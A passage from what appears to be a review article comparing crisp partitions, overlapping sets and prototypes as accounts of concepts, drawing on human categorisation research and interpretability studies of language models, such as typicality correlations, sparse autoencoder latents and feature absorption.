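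A crisp boundary that moves from one occasion to the next also looks graded when judgments are averaged. Johnson, Sarafoglou and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing the Threshold and Prototype Model for Gradable Adjectives*, compared this explanation with prototypes for pairs such as "cold" and "warm". They asked 98 people to judge examples on a slider and as true or false, and to state the value at which each adjective begins to apply and the values they found typical of it. They used the stated values to predict each person's judgments, once from randomly drawn thresholds and once from randomly drawn pairs of prototypes.

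Both sets of predictions came close for most people. Thresholds did slightly better, though the researchers did not test the difference formally. The similarity is unsurprising, because the two models can give identical results. Suppose someone finds 8, 10 and 12 degrees typical of a cold summer's day in London and 20, 22 and 24 typical of a warm one. Pairing each cold value with each warm one and placing a boundary at each midpoint gives nine boundaries, from 14 to 18 degrees. Six lie below 16.5 degrees, so a day at that temperature is warm to degree 6/9, or 0.67. Nine thresholds at the same midpoints would give the same degree at every temperature.

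### Representation, readout and behaviour

A concept can be crisp or graded at three levels: the stored representation, the later computation that reads it, and the resulting behaviour. For example, a network could store a membership degree of 0.82 for a penguin, compare it with a threshold of 0.8 and answer "bird". Another network could store only the label "bird" and give the same answer.

Psychologists faced this problem in the 1970s, when they debated whether people store mental images as picture-like arrays or as abstract propositions. Anderson (1978), in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, argued that nobody can evaluate a claim about a representation without specifying the processes that operate on it, because very different representations predict the same behaviour when paired with suitable processes. Anderson made an exception for decisive physiological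 data. Neural network researchers have equivalent data because they can record and alter every activation. But a probe is a process that the researcher supplies, and the network's own later layers may use the same activation differently.

The network that Shaikh and colleagues trained on pictures of coloured shapes has a graded representation with a crisp readout. It represents each concept as a bell curve on an axis, with "medium" centred at −0.20, between "small" at −0.93 and "large" at 0.56. Moving gradually along the shape axis produces figures between a triangle and a circle. But to name a shape, the classifier picks the closest of the three curves, so it always gives one answer. It was right on new pictures 97 to 100 percent of the time, depending on the property.

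Language models also appear to have crisp readouts. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) recorded the activation of the last token in each of two prompts after the first layer. They then replaced the first activation with points along the straight line to the second and measured how far the model's final activation moved. For dissimilar prompts, such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same prompt with "in" instead of "very", the final activation hardly changed at first, jumped near the middle and then levelled off. For similar prompts, it changed at a roughly steady rate.

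That contrast rests mainly on three hand-written pairs of each kind in one small model, and it was weaker in larger models. There is better evidence for the jump itself, which grew sharper with model size and training across 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts and did not appear in untrained models. The researchers saw similar results in several other model families, though not in Gemma. A single jump crossed hundreds or thousands of the boundaries where individual units switch on or off. The larger regions separated by these jumps might therefore provide the grouping of polytopes that Black and colleagues could not get from the mathematics alone. However, these are regions of similar output, and the activations on either side of a jump vary smoothly along the line.

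*Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (Cacioli, 2026) found a boundary in the representation itself. The study recorded how six language models represented the numbers from 4 to 20 and compared the distances between those representations with two formulas. One formula used only the difference between the numbers' logarithms. The other added a fixed amount for pairs on opposite sides of 10, where numerals go from one digit to two. The second formula fitted better in every layer of the main analysis, in all six models. Crossing the boundary accounted for another 5 to 27 percent of the variation in distance. The effect was larger at 100, but small or absent at control positions such as 15 and 150.

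The logarithms alone already fitted well, so these representations are graded, with a step in them. Gemma and Qwen could identify which numbers had one digit, but Llama, Mistral and Phi could not, even though their activations had the same kind of step. The step probably reflects how numerals are written more than what they mean, because Cacioli found nothing comparable between cold and hot temperatures.

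Behaviour can also look graded only because researchers have averaged it across people. Hampton notes that if 60 percent of people call chess a sport, everyone might be unsure, or they might all be certain but disagree. The psychologists Michael McCloskey and Sam Glucksberg asked people the same questions twice, a few weeks apart. People often changed their answers about borderline items, but less often than they disagreed with one another, so the graded pattern comes partly from individual uncertainty and partly from disagreement between people.

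In the same data, which cover 482 items in 17 categories, the share of people who answered "yes" rose with typicality along an S-shaped curve. Hampton's *Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories* found systematic departures from that curve and traced some of them to unfamiliar items and to associations unrelated to membership. Typicality ratings are therefore an imperfect measure of the similarity people use to categorise.

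### Four differences that remain

The models' predictions still differ when an activation moves. At the point (7,4), the first number exceeds the second by 3, as the robin's does, so the linear classifier gives it the same score of 18 and the same degree of 0.99. A partition or a crisp set also treats the two alike. But the point is 4.2 units from the bird prototype, so in a prototype model it should be a much worse example of a bird than the robin. Evidence for a centre therefore has to come from moving an activation parallel to the boundary, or from a decline in typicality on the far side of the centre. The experiments in "Does a network record how typical a member is?" bear on this difference.

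If concepts are overlapping sets, adding a property should leave the others unchanged, apart from some interference. In the version of the example whose third number marks flight, changing the penguin from (3,2,0) to (3,2,1) adds it to "flies" and keeps it in "bird" and "winged animal". In a prototype model with the bird prototype at (4,1,1), the same change reduces the penguin's squared distance from 3 to 2, so it also becomes more of a bird. A prototype model can avoid this by measuring distance only in the relevant dimensions, as Gärdenfors does with "red". In a partition, a new label replaces the old one if both are values of the same variable, but labels from other variables can stay the same.

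The models also disagree about subcategories. If the set of penguins lies inside the set of birds, nothing can be a penguin without being a bird. Partitions give the same guarantee when a finer partition divides up the cells of a coarser one. Prototypes allow something to be a penguin to a higher degree than it is a bird. For example, if membership in "penguin" is $e^{-d^2/2}$, where $d$ is the distance from (3,2), then the point (2.5, 2.5) is a penguin to degree 0.78 but, by the logistic formula, a bird only to degree 0.5. "Do concepts combine and nest as sets do?" covers the evidence on subcategories and added properties.

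The last difference is in what the models predict when a point moves further in one direction, which matters for steering and so for the section "What each model implies for editing a learned value". If a point moves from the robin at (4,1) away from the mammals, to (7,−2) and then (10,−5), its label in the partition stays "bird". Its membership in a crisp set doesn't change either, even if the value of the latent behind that set keeps rising. Its closeness to the bird prototype, however, is highest at the robin and then declines.

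Some graded concepts have an ideal instead of a centre, though. Hampton's examples include "tall" and "bully". The more aggressive and hateful people are, the better they exemplify a bully, with no obvious upper limit. Even "weapon" is partly like this, since people's ratings depend in part on how well an item does its job. A prototype theorist has to say in advance which kind of concept "honest" is, because otherwise both a peak and a steady rise would count as confirmation. A breakdown at extreme strengths isn't good evidence for a centre, because the activation may have left the range that later layers can handle.

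The table gives the predictions of each model in its plain form, without added thresholds, restricted dimensions or ideals.

| | Partition | Overlapping sets | Prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does distance from the centre matter beyond the side of the boundary? | No | No | Yes, membership falls with distance |
| Does adding a property preserve the others? | Only those that belong to other variables | Yes, apart from interference | Not always, because distances to other prototypes can change |
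| Do subcategories stay inside their parents? | Yes, if the finer partition divides the coarser one | Yes, if one set contains the other | Not necessarily |
| Does moving further along a direction keep strengthening the concept? | No, the label stays the same until the next boundary | No, membership stays the same once the item is in the set | Only up to the centre, after which it weakens |

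## Does a network record how typical a member is?

Of the three models in their plain forms, only the prototype model makes a member's distance from the centre matter. Researchers have compared such distances with human typicality ratings in dozens of language models. These ratings seem the natural human data to use, but people give graded ratings even for categories that have no degrees of membership.

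Armstrong, Gleitman and Gleitman (1983), in *What some concepts might not be*, tested eight categories. Four were everyday categories from earlier experiments (sport, vehicle, fruit and vegetable), and four had exact definitions or seemed to (odd number, even number, female and plane geometry figure). They first repeated one of Rosch's rating experiments, and people rated some odd numbers as better examples than others, just as they did with fruit. They then timed people as they verified that an item belonged to its category. People responded faster to better examples in both kinds of category. In the third experiment, new participants first said whether membership in each category was a matter of degree. Participants who said it was not, for categories such as odd number, still gave the members graded ratings.

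So neither ratings nor response times can establish that membership comes in degrees. Armstrong and colleagues argued that theories built on features are too limited to describe mental categories in general, and they did not take this result as support for definitions. Their argument would also count against the overlapping-sets model.

Asking people directly about membership gives better evidence that it is vague. In *Natural categories*, McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978) had 30 students decide whether each of 540 items belonged to a category, in each of two sessions. Another 24 students rated how typical the items were. Nearly everyone agreed that a chair is furniture and a cucumber is not, and gave the same answer both times. For items of intermediate typicality, such as bookends, the students disagreed with one another and often with their own earlier answers. The textbook chapter *Nature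 of Categories* describes another study with similar borderline cases, where people barely accepted sinks as kitchen utensils and barely excluded sponges.

Typicality and membership did not always rise together in these data. In one category, people accepted an item with a typicality of 7.33 out of 10 as a member in 87 percent of their answers, but accepted an item rated 8.04 in only 47 percent. McCloskey and Glucksberg concluded that natural categories are fuzzy sets without clear boundaries, though a sharp boundary that moves between occasions would produce much the same answers.

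If a network's activations match typicality ratings, they preserve differences among the members of a category. This rules out a partition that collapses all the members to a single point, but the category could still have a sharp boundary. A mismatch would be stronger evidence against the prototype model, provided that the researchers had measured the right distance.

### Clusters and typicality in forty models

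Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, digitised the data from McCloskey and Glucksberg and from two of Rosch's studies, which together cover 1,049 items in 34 categories. They tested more than 40 models, most of them language models with 300 million to 72 billion parameters. For each item, they recorded the fixed vector that a model assigns to the word on input and the activations in every hidden layer after the model read a sentence such as "This is a robin."

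They first asked whether the vectors fall into human categories. A standard algorithm, k-means, sorted the items into as many clusters as there were categories, placing each item in the cluster with the nearest average. The researchers scored the result by adjusted mutual information (AMI). Mutual information $I$ measures how much an item's cluster reveals about its category, in bits. Even random clusters reveal a little by luck, so the score subtracts the average $E$ for random clusters of the same sizes:

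$$\text{AMI} = \frac{I - E}{\bar H - E}$$

Here $\bar H$ is the average entropy of the two groupings, and $I$ equals $\bar H$ when the groupings match perfectly. Suppose the algorithm sorts two birds and two fruits into two clusters of two. It can do this in three ways. One reproduces the categories, so $I$ is 1 bit. The other two mix birds with fruits, so $I$ is 0. The average, $E$, is therefore 1/3 bit. With $\bar H = 1$, the matching clusters score 1 and the mixed ones score −0.5, so the average score over all three is 0.

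The fixed vectors scored about 0.45 on average, and the best layers about 0.55. BERT-large, with 340 million parameters, reached 0.60, matching or beating models a hundred times larger. But these figures may be too high. In an appendix table of scores for fixed vectors, none is above 0.29 and most of those for Llama and Qwen models are below 0.1, which is hard to reconcile with an average of 0.45. The agreement with human categories therefore looks real, but its size is uncertain.

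For typicality, Shani and colleagues computed the cosine similarity between each item and the name of its category, such as "robin" and "bird". They compared these similarities with human ratings by Spearman's rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the items. If there are $n$ items without ties, and $d_i$ is the difference between item $i$'s places in the two orders, then

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

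Spearman's $\rho$ is 1 when two rankings have the same order and −1 when one reverses the other. Suppose people rank four birds from most to least typical as robin, owl, duck, penguin, and a model ranks them duck, owl, robin, penguin. The robin and the duck are each two places off, so the squared differences add up to 8 and $\rho$ is 0.2.

With fixed vectors, most of the decoders (models trained to predict the next token) had typicality correlations below 0.15. BERT-large reached 0.25 to 0.38, depending on the dataset. Word2Vec, a 2013 method that gives each word a single vector, reached 0.35 to 0.44 and beat every decoder on all three datasets. The layers whose clusters best matched human categories usually had weaker typicality correlations than the fixed vectors. In the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, the correlations in those layers were −0.11, 0.02 and 0.05.

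These numbers fit the partition model, because the category boundaries are present but the gradient inside them is almost absent. But comparing members with the category's name is a doubtful test of the prototype model, because the vector for the word "bird" may not lie at the centre of the vectors for birds. Captions in the paper describe a comparison with the centre of the cluster instead, so it is not entirely clear which distance the correlations are based on.

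Shani and colleagues attribute the missing gradient to compression. They score a grouping by adding the information it keeps about individual items to the average squared distance of items from their cluster's mean, and they count lower scores as more efficient. The models' clusters scored lower than human categories at every number of clusters, and the researchers infer that models give up nuance for efficiency where people do not. But the comparison favours the models, because k-means forms their clusters by reducing those same squared distances. Human categories have no coordinates of their own, so they have to be placed in a model's space to be scored this way, and nobody chose them to be compact there.

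### Studies that find closer agreement

A model's predictions can also reflect typicality. *Do language models learn typicality judgments from text?* (Misra, Ettinger and Rayz, 2021) measured the probability of "bird" as the completion of "A robin is a", and did the same for 565 items that Rosch's students had rated. The correlations between the probabilities and the ratings ranged from 0.24 to 0.41 and were generally higher for larger models. Simple word association may explain some of the correlation, since a baseline that only counted sequences of up to five words did nearly as well as several of the smaller models.

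In a second test, Misra and colleagues told the models that robins "can dax", a made-up property, and measured the probability they then assigned to the statement that all birds can dax. People generalise more readily from typical members of a category. The models showed a modest version of this effect after the researchers corrected for the models' tendency to repeat the made-up phrase after any category name.

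*Using Artificial Populations to Study Psychological Phenomena in Neural Models* repeated the first test on 50 variants of each model, made by switching off a random tenth of its units. The overall correlation was lower than in the original models, which suggests that results from a single model overstate the effect. The correlation was significant within almost every category, but not within tools or vegetables. Typicality accounted for up to about 20 percent of the variation in probability in categories whose items were common in the training data. Typical items were no more frequent in that data than atypical ones, so word frequency doesn't explain the result.

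Rosch's ratings were published decades ago, so a recent model's training data may include descriptions of them. *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* (Pedrotti, Rambelli and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by using unpublished data from 365 Italian speakers, who had listed kinds of 187 everyday things, such as glasses or dogs. The researchers paired the kind that came to mind most readily with the one that came least readily, and checked which one the models gave a higher probability in a sentence of the form "X is a type of Y". Llama-3.1-70B favored the kind that came to mind more readily 73 percent of the time for categories with up to five kinds, but 61 percent of the time for those with more than ten, where guessing would give 50 percent. The paper also cites a study in which ChatGPT's direct ratings of typicality correlated with people's at 0.60 to 0.64.

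Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report the closest agreement, in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*. They gave a model a description such as "Earth's natural satellite", rather than the word "moon", and recorded the activation from which the model then produced the word. Before each description, the model saw examples of other descriptions paired with their words. With 24 examples, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 produced exactly the right word 89 percent of the time.

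A prototype rule then sorted the resulting vectors into human categories with 90.6 percent accuracy, against 77.9 percent for older word vectors. A rule that used stored examples did about as well as the prototype rule. The two rules can perform similarly when each category's members lie in one compact group, because their average represents them adequately. The result therefore doesn't show whether the model has a single centre for each category.

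Xu and colleagues also used the vectors to predict human ratings on 52 scales, such as the speed of animals. The median correlation was 0.82, and 48 of the 52 correlations exceeded 0.5. The weakest was for clothing rated by age. The vectors did less well at predicting which of three objects people would pick as the odd one out. They predicted 52 percent of choices, against a ceiling of 68 percent set by how much people agreed with each other. The largest errors concerned colour and texture, which text describes poorly.

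| Study | What the researchers took from the model | Human data | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shani and colleagues | Similarity of item and category vectors | Typicality ratings from three older studies | Mostly below 0.2 |
| Misra and colleagues | Probability of the category's name after the item | Rosch's typicality ratings | 0.24 to 0.41 |
| ChatGPT study cited by Pedrotti and colleagues | Typicality ratings written by the model | Typicality ratings | 0.60 to 0.64 |
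| Xu and colleagues | Vectors from descriptions, read along 52 scales | Ratings of properties such as speed | Median 0.82 |

### Models, items or methods

Differences between models explain little of this spread, since the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 is in both the top and bottom rows. Shani and colleagues found correlations of at most about 0.16 on the typicality datasets, whichever of the model's vectors they used, but Xu and colleagues could read the relative speed of animals from the same model very well.

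The choice of items cannot explain the difference either. Shani and colleagues and Misra and colleagues both used the ratings Rosch published in 1975, and both tested models from the GPT-2 and RoBERTa families. The vectors of GPT-2 Medium and RoBERTa-large had correlations of at most 0.11 with those ratings, while every neural model in the sentence test scored at least 0.24. Ambiguous words may contribute a little to the difference. For example, "bat" has one input vector for both the animal and the sports equipment, and a description avoids this ambiguity. But half of the items in the typicality datasets have at most two dictionary senses.

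That leaves the methods, which measure different things. None of the 52 scales measures typicality. A cheetah can be the fastest animal without being the most typical, so the correlation can be high for speed but low for typicality. Still, the results on these scales are good evidence that activations retain graded differences among the members of a category.

Cosine similarity can also miss a typicality gradient that is present, because it weighs every dimension of the activation equally. In the example from earlier sections, the robin is at (4,1), the penguin at (3,2) and the bird prototype at (4,1). A third number could measure something unrelated to being a bird, such as how formal the word is. If it is 10 for the robin and 0 for the other two, the robin's cosine similarity to the prototype falls from 1 to 0.38, while the penguin's stays at 0.94. The penguin now appears far more typical,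 but a probe that used only the first two numbers would still rank the robin first.

*Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (2026) also found that models' agreement with people depended on the method, using sentences that included sarcasm and slang. GPT, the best of four models, gave ratings that typically correlated with people's at 0.60 to 0.90. All the models agreed with people much less when the researchers instead compared the pattern of similarities among the sentences.

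The low correlations therefore count against one version of the prototype model, in which typicality is closeness to the category in the whole activation space, but not against a version like Gärdenfors's, which measures distance only in the relevant dimensions. A fairer test would train a probe on typicality ratings for some categories and try it on others. If the probe transferred, the network would have a general record of typicality, not just properties, such as size and flight, from which a probe can compute typicality.

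### Typicality as a count of shared latents

Rosch and Mervis had traced typicality to shared attributes, so the latents of a sparse autoencoder look like a promising place to find it. If latents correspond to attributes such as having feathers, a robin should share more of them with "bird" than a penguin does. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, tested this on the same human data as Shani and colleagues. They listed the latents that were active on each word and measured the overlap between two lists $A$ and $B$ as

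$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

They had first checked that such lists carry some meaning. In wide autoencoders trained on artificial activations with known features, a combination of two features activated nearly the same latents as the two features did separately. In ordinary text, passages with overlapping latents often shared a subject, such as political conferences.

The overlaps hardly correlated with typicality. In the main experiment, on the small language model Gemma 3 270M, the correlations for individual categories scattered around zero. Each category had its own correlation, so differences between categories cannot have hidden a gradient within them. The overlaps also recovered the human categories slightly less well than ordinary vectors, and they followed the model's own cosine similarities more closely than people's judgments. Larger models, up to 27 billion parameters,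 and other kinds of autoencoder gave broadly similar results.

This result counts against the simplest form of the overlapping-sets model, in which typicality is a count of shared features. It is less damaging to Tversky's contrast model, which can weight features differently. The measure $J$ counts every latent equally, including any that respond to a word's spelling, and each latent that "robin" does not share with "bird" lowers its score. Suppose "bird" has four active latents. If "robin" has three of these and five others, it scores 3/9, or 0.33, while if "penguin" has only two of the four and no others, it scores 2/4, or 0.5. Words with several tokens also tend to score lower, because Bolik and colleagues pool the latents from all of a word's tokens, which makes the list longer.

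$J$ also leaves out how strongly each latent responds. It counts a barely active latent as much as one at its maximum, so it could not detect degree of membership if that lies in the strength of the response.

### When latents can only be on or off

Removing the activation strengths is one way to find out what they contribute. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) did this because many latents make sense only where they are strongly active. For instance, one latent in the small language model SmolLM2-135M responded to documentation inside Python code over the top 70% of its range and to all sorts of text below that. Quirke and colleagues suspected that autoencoders store uninterpretable information in the exact strengths.

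Their binary version keeps the $k$ largest latents for each token and sets all of them to 1. In the two-number example, latents along the two axes would take the values 4 and 1 for the robin, 3 and 2 for the penguin, and 2 and 3 for the bat. The binary version turns all three into 1 and 1, so it needs further latents to distinguish the animals.

Most of the experiments used a close relative of the autoencoder that predicts a network component's output from its input. To score a latent, one language model described it from examples, and another used the description to judge whether the latent was active on a highlighted token. Without any weighting, binary latents matched or beat ordinary ones in every layer. One of the best binary latents responded to forms of the verb "search".

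However, the language model made worse predictions when given the binary version's reconstructed output than when given the ordinary version's. The binary version also developed some latents that were active very often, including one that was active on more than half of all tokens, while no ordinary latent in the same layer was active on more than a tenth. These very frequent latents were hard to interpret, and when latents were weighted by how often they were active, the ordinary version scored slightly higher.

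If the strengths were only noise around a yes-or-no answer, removing them would not have made the results worse. The network's activations evidently contain graded information that a list of memberships leaves out. Quirke and colleagues suspect that this information moved into the frequent latents, and that some mixing of meanings can't be eliminated. But the result doesn't show that the strengths are degrees of membership. If they were, a latent should activate weakly on marginal cases of its concept, such as a sponge for the concept of a kitchen utensil. The Python latent's weak activations came from text that had little to do with Python.

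### Reliable signals at the top of the range

Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, studied strength using concept vectors, mostly from linear probes and averages over examples. They scored every token (in images, a small patch) by the dot product of its activation with a concept's vector. They then compared the scores of tokens that people had labelled as part of the concept with those of tokens from images or texts that did not contain it.

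The scores of tokens inside and outside a concept overlapped heavily. For one set of images, only about 40 percent of the tokens inside a concept scored higher than 98 percent of those outside it, even in the best layers. But most images that contained the concept had at least one token with a very high score, so the researchers predicted that a concept was present if any token scored above a high threshold.

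On a set of everyday photographs, this rule reached an F1 of 0.83, compared with 0.69 for the next best method, asking the model whether the concept was present. It also beat the alternatives on five other sets of images and texts. The rule usually performed best when the threshold admitted only the top 5 to 10 percent of tokens inside the concept. A lower threshold admitted more genuine tokens but too many false ones.

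A model of attention explains how the top scores could pull away. Let $s_i$ be token $i$'s score for a concept, and suppose that an attention head reads and writes only along that concept's vector. The score in the next layer is then

$$s_i' = s_i + \lambda \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, s_j, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{\gamma s_i s_j}}{\sum_k e^{\gamma s_i s_k}}$$

where $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ set the strength of writing and reading. A token with a high score attends mostly to others with high scores, so it gains most. Suppose that out of 100 tokens, 98 score 0, one scores 1 and one scores 2, with both constants equal to 1. After one step the scores are 0.03, 1.16 and 2.73. The gap between the top two has grown from 1 to 1.57, while the gap below them has grown only to 1.13. After many layers attention settles on the most extreme tokens and the effect fades, but Goldberg and colleagues argue that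 real networks have too few layers to get that far.

The formula makes it hard to read a score as a degree of membership. In this example, the top token's score starts at twice the next token's and ends at 2.35 times it, although what the two tokens depict hasn't changed. A score of 2.73 in a late layer therefore can't mean that a token is "2.35 times as much a member" as one that scores 1.16. The order of the scores is more reliable than the distances between them.

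Sparse autoencoders were the exception in this study. When their latents were used as concept vectors, detection worked about equally well at every threshold, probably because training had already set most weak responses to zero. The result about extreme scores therefore applies mainly to probes and averages, and shouldn't be assumed to hold for every latent.

### Intensity, confidence and membership

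A strong activation might mean that an item has a lot of some property, that there is good evidence for a concept, or that the item belongs to a category to a high degree. The first reading is the natural one for properties that come in amounts, such as an animal's speed or the joy in a sentence. A cheetah ranks higher than a tortoise on a scale of speed, but that doesn't make it more of an animal.

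The scores for the photographs fit confidence better than degree of membership. Every patch of a car belongs to the same car, yet Goldberg and colleagues found that many such patches scored no higher than the background. A patch showing a wheel is probably better evidence of a car than a patch of plain grey door. In one photograph of a dog reflected in a car mirror, the patches showing the dog also score fairly high for "person", though nobody is in the picture. Dogs and people probably share features that count as partial evidence for either, which is a more plausible explanation than that the dog is partly a person. The score is still not a probability, because attention stretches it from layer to layer.

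The case for membership is the weakest of the three, but it hasn't had a proper test. Old psychological data could supply one. McCloskey and Glucksberg recorded both how typical each item was and how many students accepted it as a member, and the two measures order some items differently. The strength of a latent for "furniture" would be a good candidate for a degree of membership if it followed the share of students who accepted each item more closely than it followed the typicality ratings, and if it was equally high for all the undisputed members. The odd numbers from Armstrong and colleagues could serve as a control. If a latent for odd numbers responded more strongly to the ones people call good examples, it would have to be measuring something other than membership.

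## Do concepts combine and nest as sets do?

Sets combine by simple rules. The set of striped apples is the overlap of the striped things and the apples, so every striped apple is an apple. Graded membership needs rules of its own, and fuzzy logic supplies them. An item belongs to "A and B" to the lower of its two degrees, and to "not A" to whatever degree is left over from 1:

$$\mu_{A \text{ and } B}(x) = \min\big(\mu_A(x),\, \mu_B(x)\big) \qquad\qquad \mu_{\text{not } A}(x) = 1 - \mu_A(x)$$

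In 1981, the psychologists Daniel Osherson and Edward Smith objected that these rules give wrong answers when the degrees come from closeness to a prototype. Suppose a striped apple matches the prototype of a striped thing to degree 0.7 and the prototype of an apple only to degree 0.5, because apples seldom have such stripes. The first rule makes it a striped apple only to degree 0.5, though it may be as good a striped apple as anyone could find. The two rules together also fail on contradictions. If an item is an apple to degree 0.5, they make it both an apple and not an apple to degree 0.5, when the correct degree is 0.

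### Brown apples and pet fish

Smith and Osherson (1982), in *Conceptual Combination And Fuzzy Set Theory*, tested the first rule on other people's judgments. Three groups of 20 people saw 48 pictures of objects. One group rated how well each picture illustrated an adjective, another how well it illustrated a noun, and the third how well it illustrated the combination. The table gives the average ratings, on a ten-point scale, for pictures that had the property in question.

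| Kind of combination | Adjective | Noun | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjective counts against the noun ("brown apple") | 6.93 | 3.54 | 8.52 |
| Adjective is neutral ("sliced apple") | 8.71 | 7.25 | 8.65 |
| Adjective counts in favour of the noun ("red apple") | 8.50 | 7.81 | 8.87 |

Under the rule, the last number in each row should equal the lower of the other two. It is higher in every row, by almost half the scale for combinations like "brown apple". The average of the other two ratings is also too low. The higher of the two matches the last number in the last two rows, but fuzzy logic already uses that rule for "or".

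However, these ratings measure typicality, and a brown apple is clearly an apple. If a pictured object is fully brown and fully an apple, the rule correctly makes it fully a brown apple. The data are therefore stronger evidence against treating typicality as degree of membership than against the rule.

*Typicality and Compositionality* (Hampton and Jönsson, 2012) recounts another of Osherson and Smith's examples, which is a problem for every rule of this kind. A figure halfway between a circle and a square is an equally good example of each, but it is a much better round square than round circle. Any rule that works only from degrees must give the same answer for both, because the degrees that go into it are the same. Osherson and Smith concluded that membership and typicality need separate theories, with only membership following logic.

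Hans Kamp and Barbara Partee replied in *Prototype theory and compositionality* (1995) that most of the trouble comes from fuzzy logic, not from prototypes. They replaced fuzzy logic with supervaluation theory, in which a vague category can be given many reasonable sharp boundaries, and an item's degree of membership is the share of those boundaries that include it. No boundary puts an item both inside and outside "apple", so the degree for "an apple that is not an apple" is always zero. The striped apple remains a problem, because any boundaries that make something a striped apple also make it an apple, so its degree as a striped apple can't be higher than its degree as an apple.

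Kamp and Partee's remedy is to judge "striped" by comparison with other apples instead of with zebras. The philosopher Jerry Fodor objected that we can compare an item with the striped apples only if we already know how "striped" and "apple" combine.

Hampton replies that people merge the two prototypes and compare the item with the result, rather than working from the two degrees. The standard example is a guppy, supposedly a poor example of a pet and of a fish but an excellent example of a pet fish. When other researchers collected ratings, guppies did not follow this pattern, though many other examples did. Pets are warm and cuddly, while fish are cold and slimy, so the merged prototype has to drop some features, and an item can match what remains better than it matched either original. The merged prototype can also have features that neither original had. For instance, people say that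 pet birds live in cages, although they don't say this of pets or of birds.

In a merged prototype, strength on one feature can make up for weakness on another. Suppose we score apples from 0 to 1 for redness and for ripeness, and count a score of at least 0.5 as red or as ripe. Let the prototype of a red ripe apple be (1, 1), and let the category include everything within a distance of 0.71, so that an apple at (0.5, 0.5) just qualifies. An apple at (0.9, 0.4) is at a distance of 0.61, so it counts as a red ripe apple even though it is not ripe. An apple at (0.6, 0.4) is just as unripe but less red, and its distance of 0.72 puts it outside the category.

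An item in the intersection of two sets must belong to both, but people don't always apply this rule to concepts. In Hampton's experiments, people judged whether items belonged to categories such as sports, games, and "sports that are also games". They sometimes accepted an item as a member of the combination after rejecting it from one of the parts. A formula based on an item's membership in the two parts predicted 90 to 95 percent of the variation in its membership in the combination. No such formula can be exact, as the round square shows, but it comes close for ordinary pairs of nouns.

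People also know that a sport that is a game must be a sport. Hampton and Jönsson suggest that people can combine prototypes in a second way, by keeping both intact, judging membership in each, and joining the two judgments with "and". This answers the objection that prototypes can't support logic, but a theory with two rules is harder to refute because one or the other will fit most of people's answers.

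Adding an adjective to a noun can also make people less confident that a property applies. In experiments that Hampton and Jönsson describe, people thought "ravens are black" was more likely to be true than "young ravens are black", which they thought was more likely than "young jungle ravens are black". If they thought one property was truer of ravens than another, they usually thought it was truer of young jungle ravens too.

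### What a noun loses when it gains an adjective

Bolik and colleagues ran a comparable test on language models. If the latents active on a word were a list of its features, the list for "yellow shovel" should contain everything on the list for "shovel", with some additions for "yellow". The researchers wrote 200 chains of phrases, each of which started from a bare noun and added up to five compatible adjectives, such as colours and sizes. They placed every phrase in the sentence "This is a …" and recorded which latents were active on the noun. If $S_0$ is the list for the bare noun and $S_k$ the list for the same noun after $k$ adjectives, the share of latents lost is

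$$R_k = \frac{|S_0 \setminus S_k|}{|S_0|}$$

$R_k$ was typically between 20 and 60 percent, whereas it would be zero if adjectives only added features. A single adjective removed about half of the latents in deep layers and fewer in early ones. Four more adjectives raised $R_k$ by roughly another 20 percentage points. The first adjective usually removed the most latents.

Autoencoders can pass this test on artificial activations. Bolik and colleagues tested up to 100 features in 50 dimensions and found that the list of latents for two features together usually had an overlap $J$ of 0.8 to 1 with the union of the two features' separate lists. The result held with 5,000 features in 1,000 dimensions as long as the autoencoder was wide enough, but narrow autoencoders lost some of the expected latents.

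An autoencoder that keeps a fixed number of latents active can't pass this test, whatever the network does. If it always keeps 50, and 10 of those active on the noun in "yellow shovel" are new, then 10 of the original 50 must have dropped out. The fixed number forces this 20 percent loss, so the loss isn't evidence about how the network represents shovels. This problem affects the autoencoders that Bolik and colleagues used for GPT-2, but their main results come from autoencoders for Gemma 3, in which the number of active latents can vary from token to token.

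In the middle layers of the smallest Gemma model, about 60 percent of the lost latents had been active earlier in the network's processing of the same phrase. On the noun itself, around 80 percent of these were close to zero when they disappeared, and few were strongly negative. The adjective had apparently let their activation fall below the threshold without pushing it in the opposite direction. In Mistral-7B, by contrast, nearly all such latents were clearly negative.

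One possible cause is interference, which the researchers simulated by adding random latent vectors to the activation for a bare noun. In the Gemma models, the simulated losses were large mainly in early and middle layers, while the real losses grew with depth, so interference is at most part of the explanation.

The experiment is good evidence against reading a list of active latents as a list of the noun's properties, but weaker evidence that the network's concepts fail to combine as sets. For example, some latents may respond only to a noun that directly follows "a". Any adjective would switch those off, even though the object is still fully a shovel. The large effect of the first adjective fits this explanation. The ravens example shows that people don't just add a property to a noun when it is modified either, although they would hardly discard half of their beliefs about shovels on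 learning that one is yellow.

### Splitting and absorption

An autoencoder can represent nested categories in several ways. In feature splitting, a small autoencoder has one latent for a broad category, such as "mathematics", and a larger one has several for its parts, such as "algebra" and "geometry". In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a simple case in the language model Gemma-2-2B, where one latent responded to tokens starting with a capital L and another to tokens starting with a lowercase l. Splitting replaces a coarse partition with a finer one, and does little harm if a researcher notices it, because the narrower latents together still cover the original category.

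Feature absorption is harder to notice. The same study describes a latent that seemed to stand for "starts with S" and matched that category with an F1 of 0.81. It was active on most tokens that start with S but not on "short", which had its own latent. That latent had absorbed the broader "starts with S" feature. Switching it off sharply reduced the model's tendency to give S as the first letter, and this effect disappeared when the researchers first removed the "starts with S" direction from the latent's vector.

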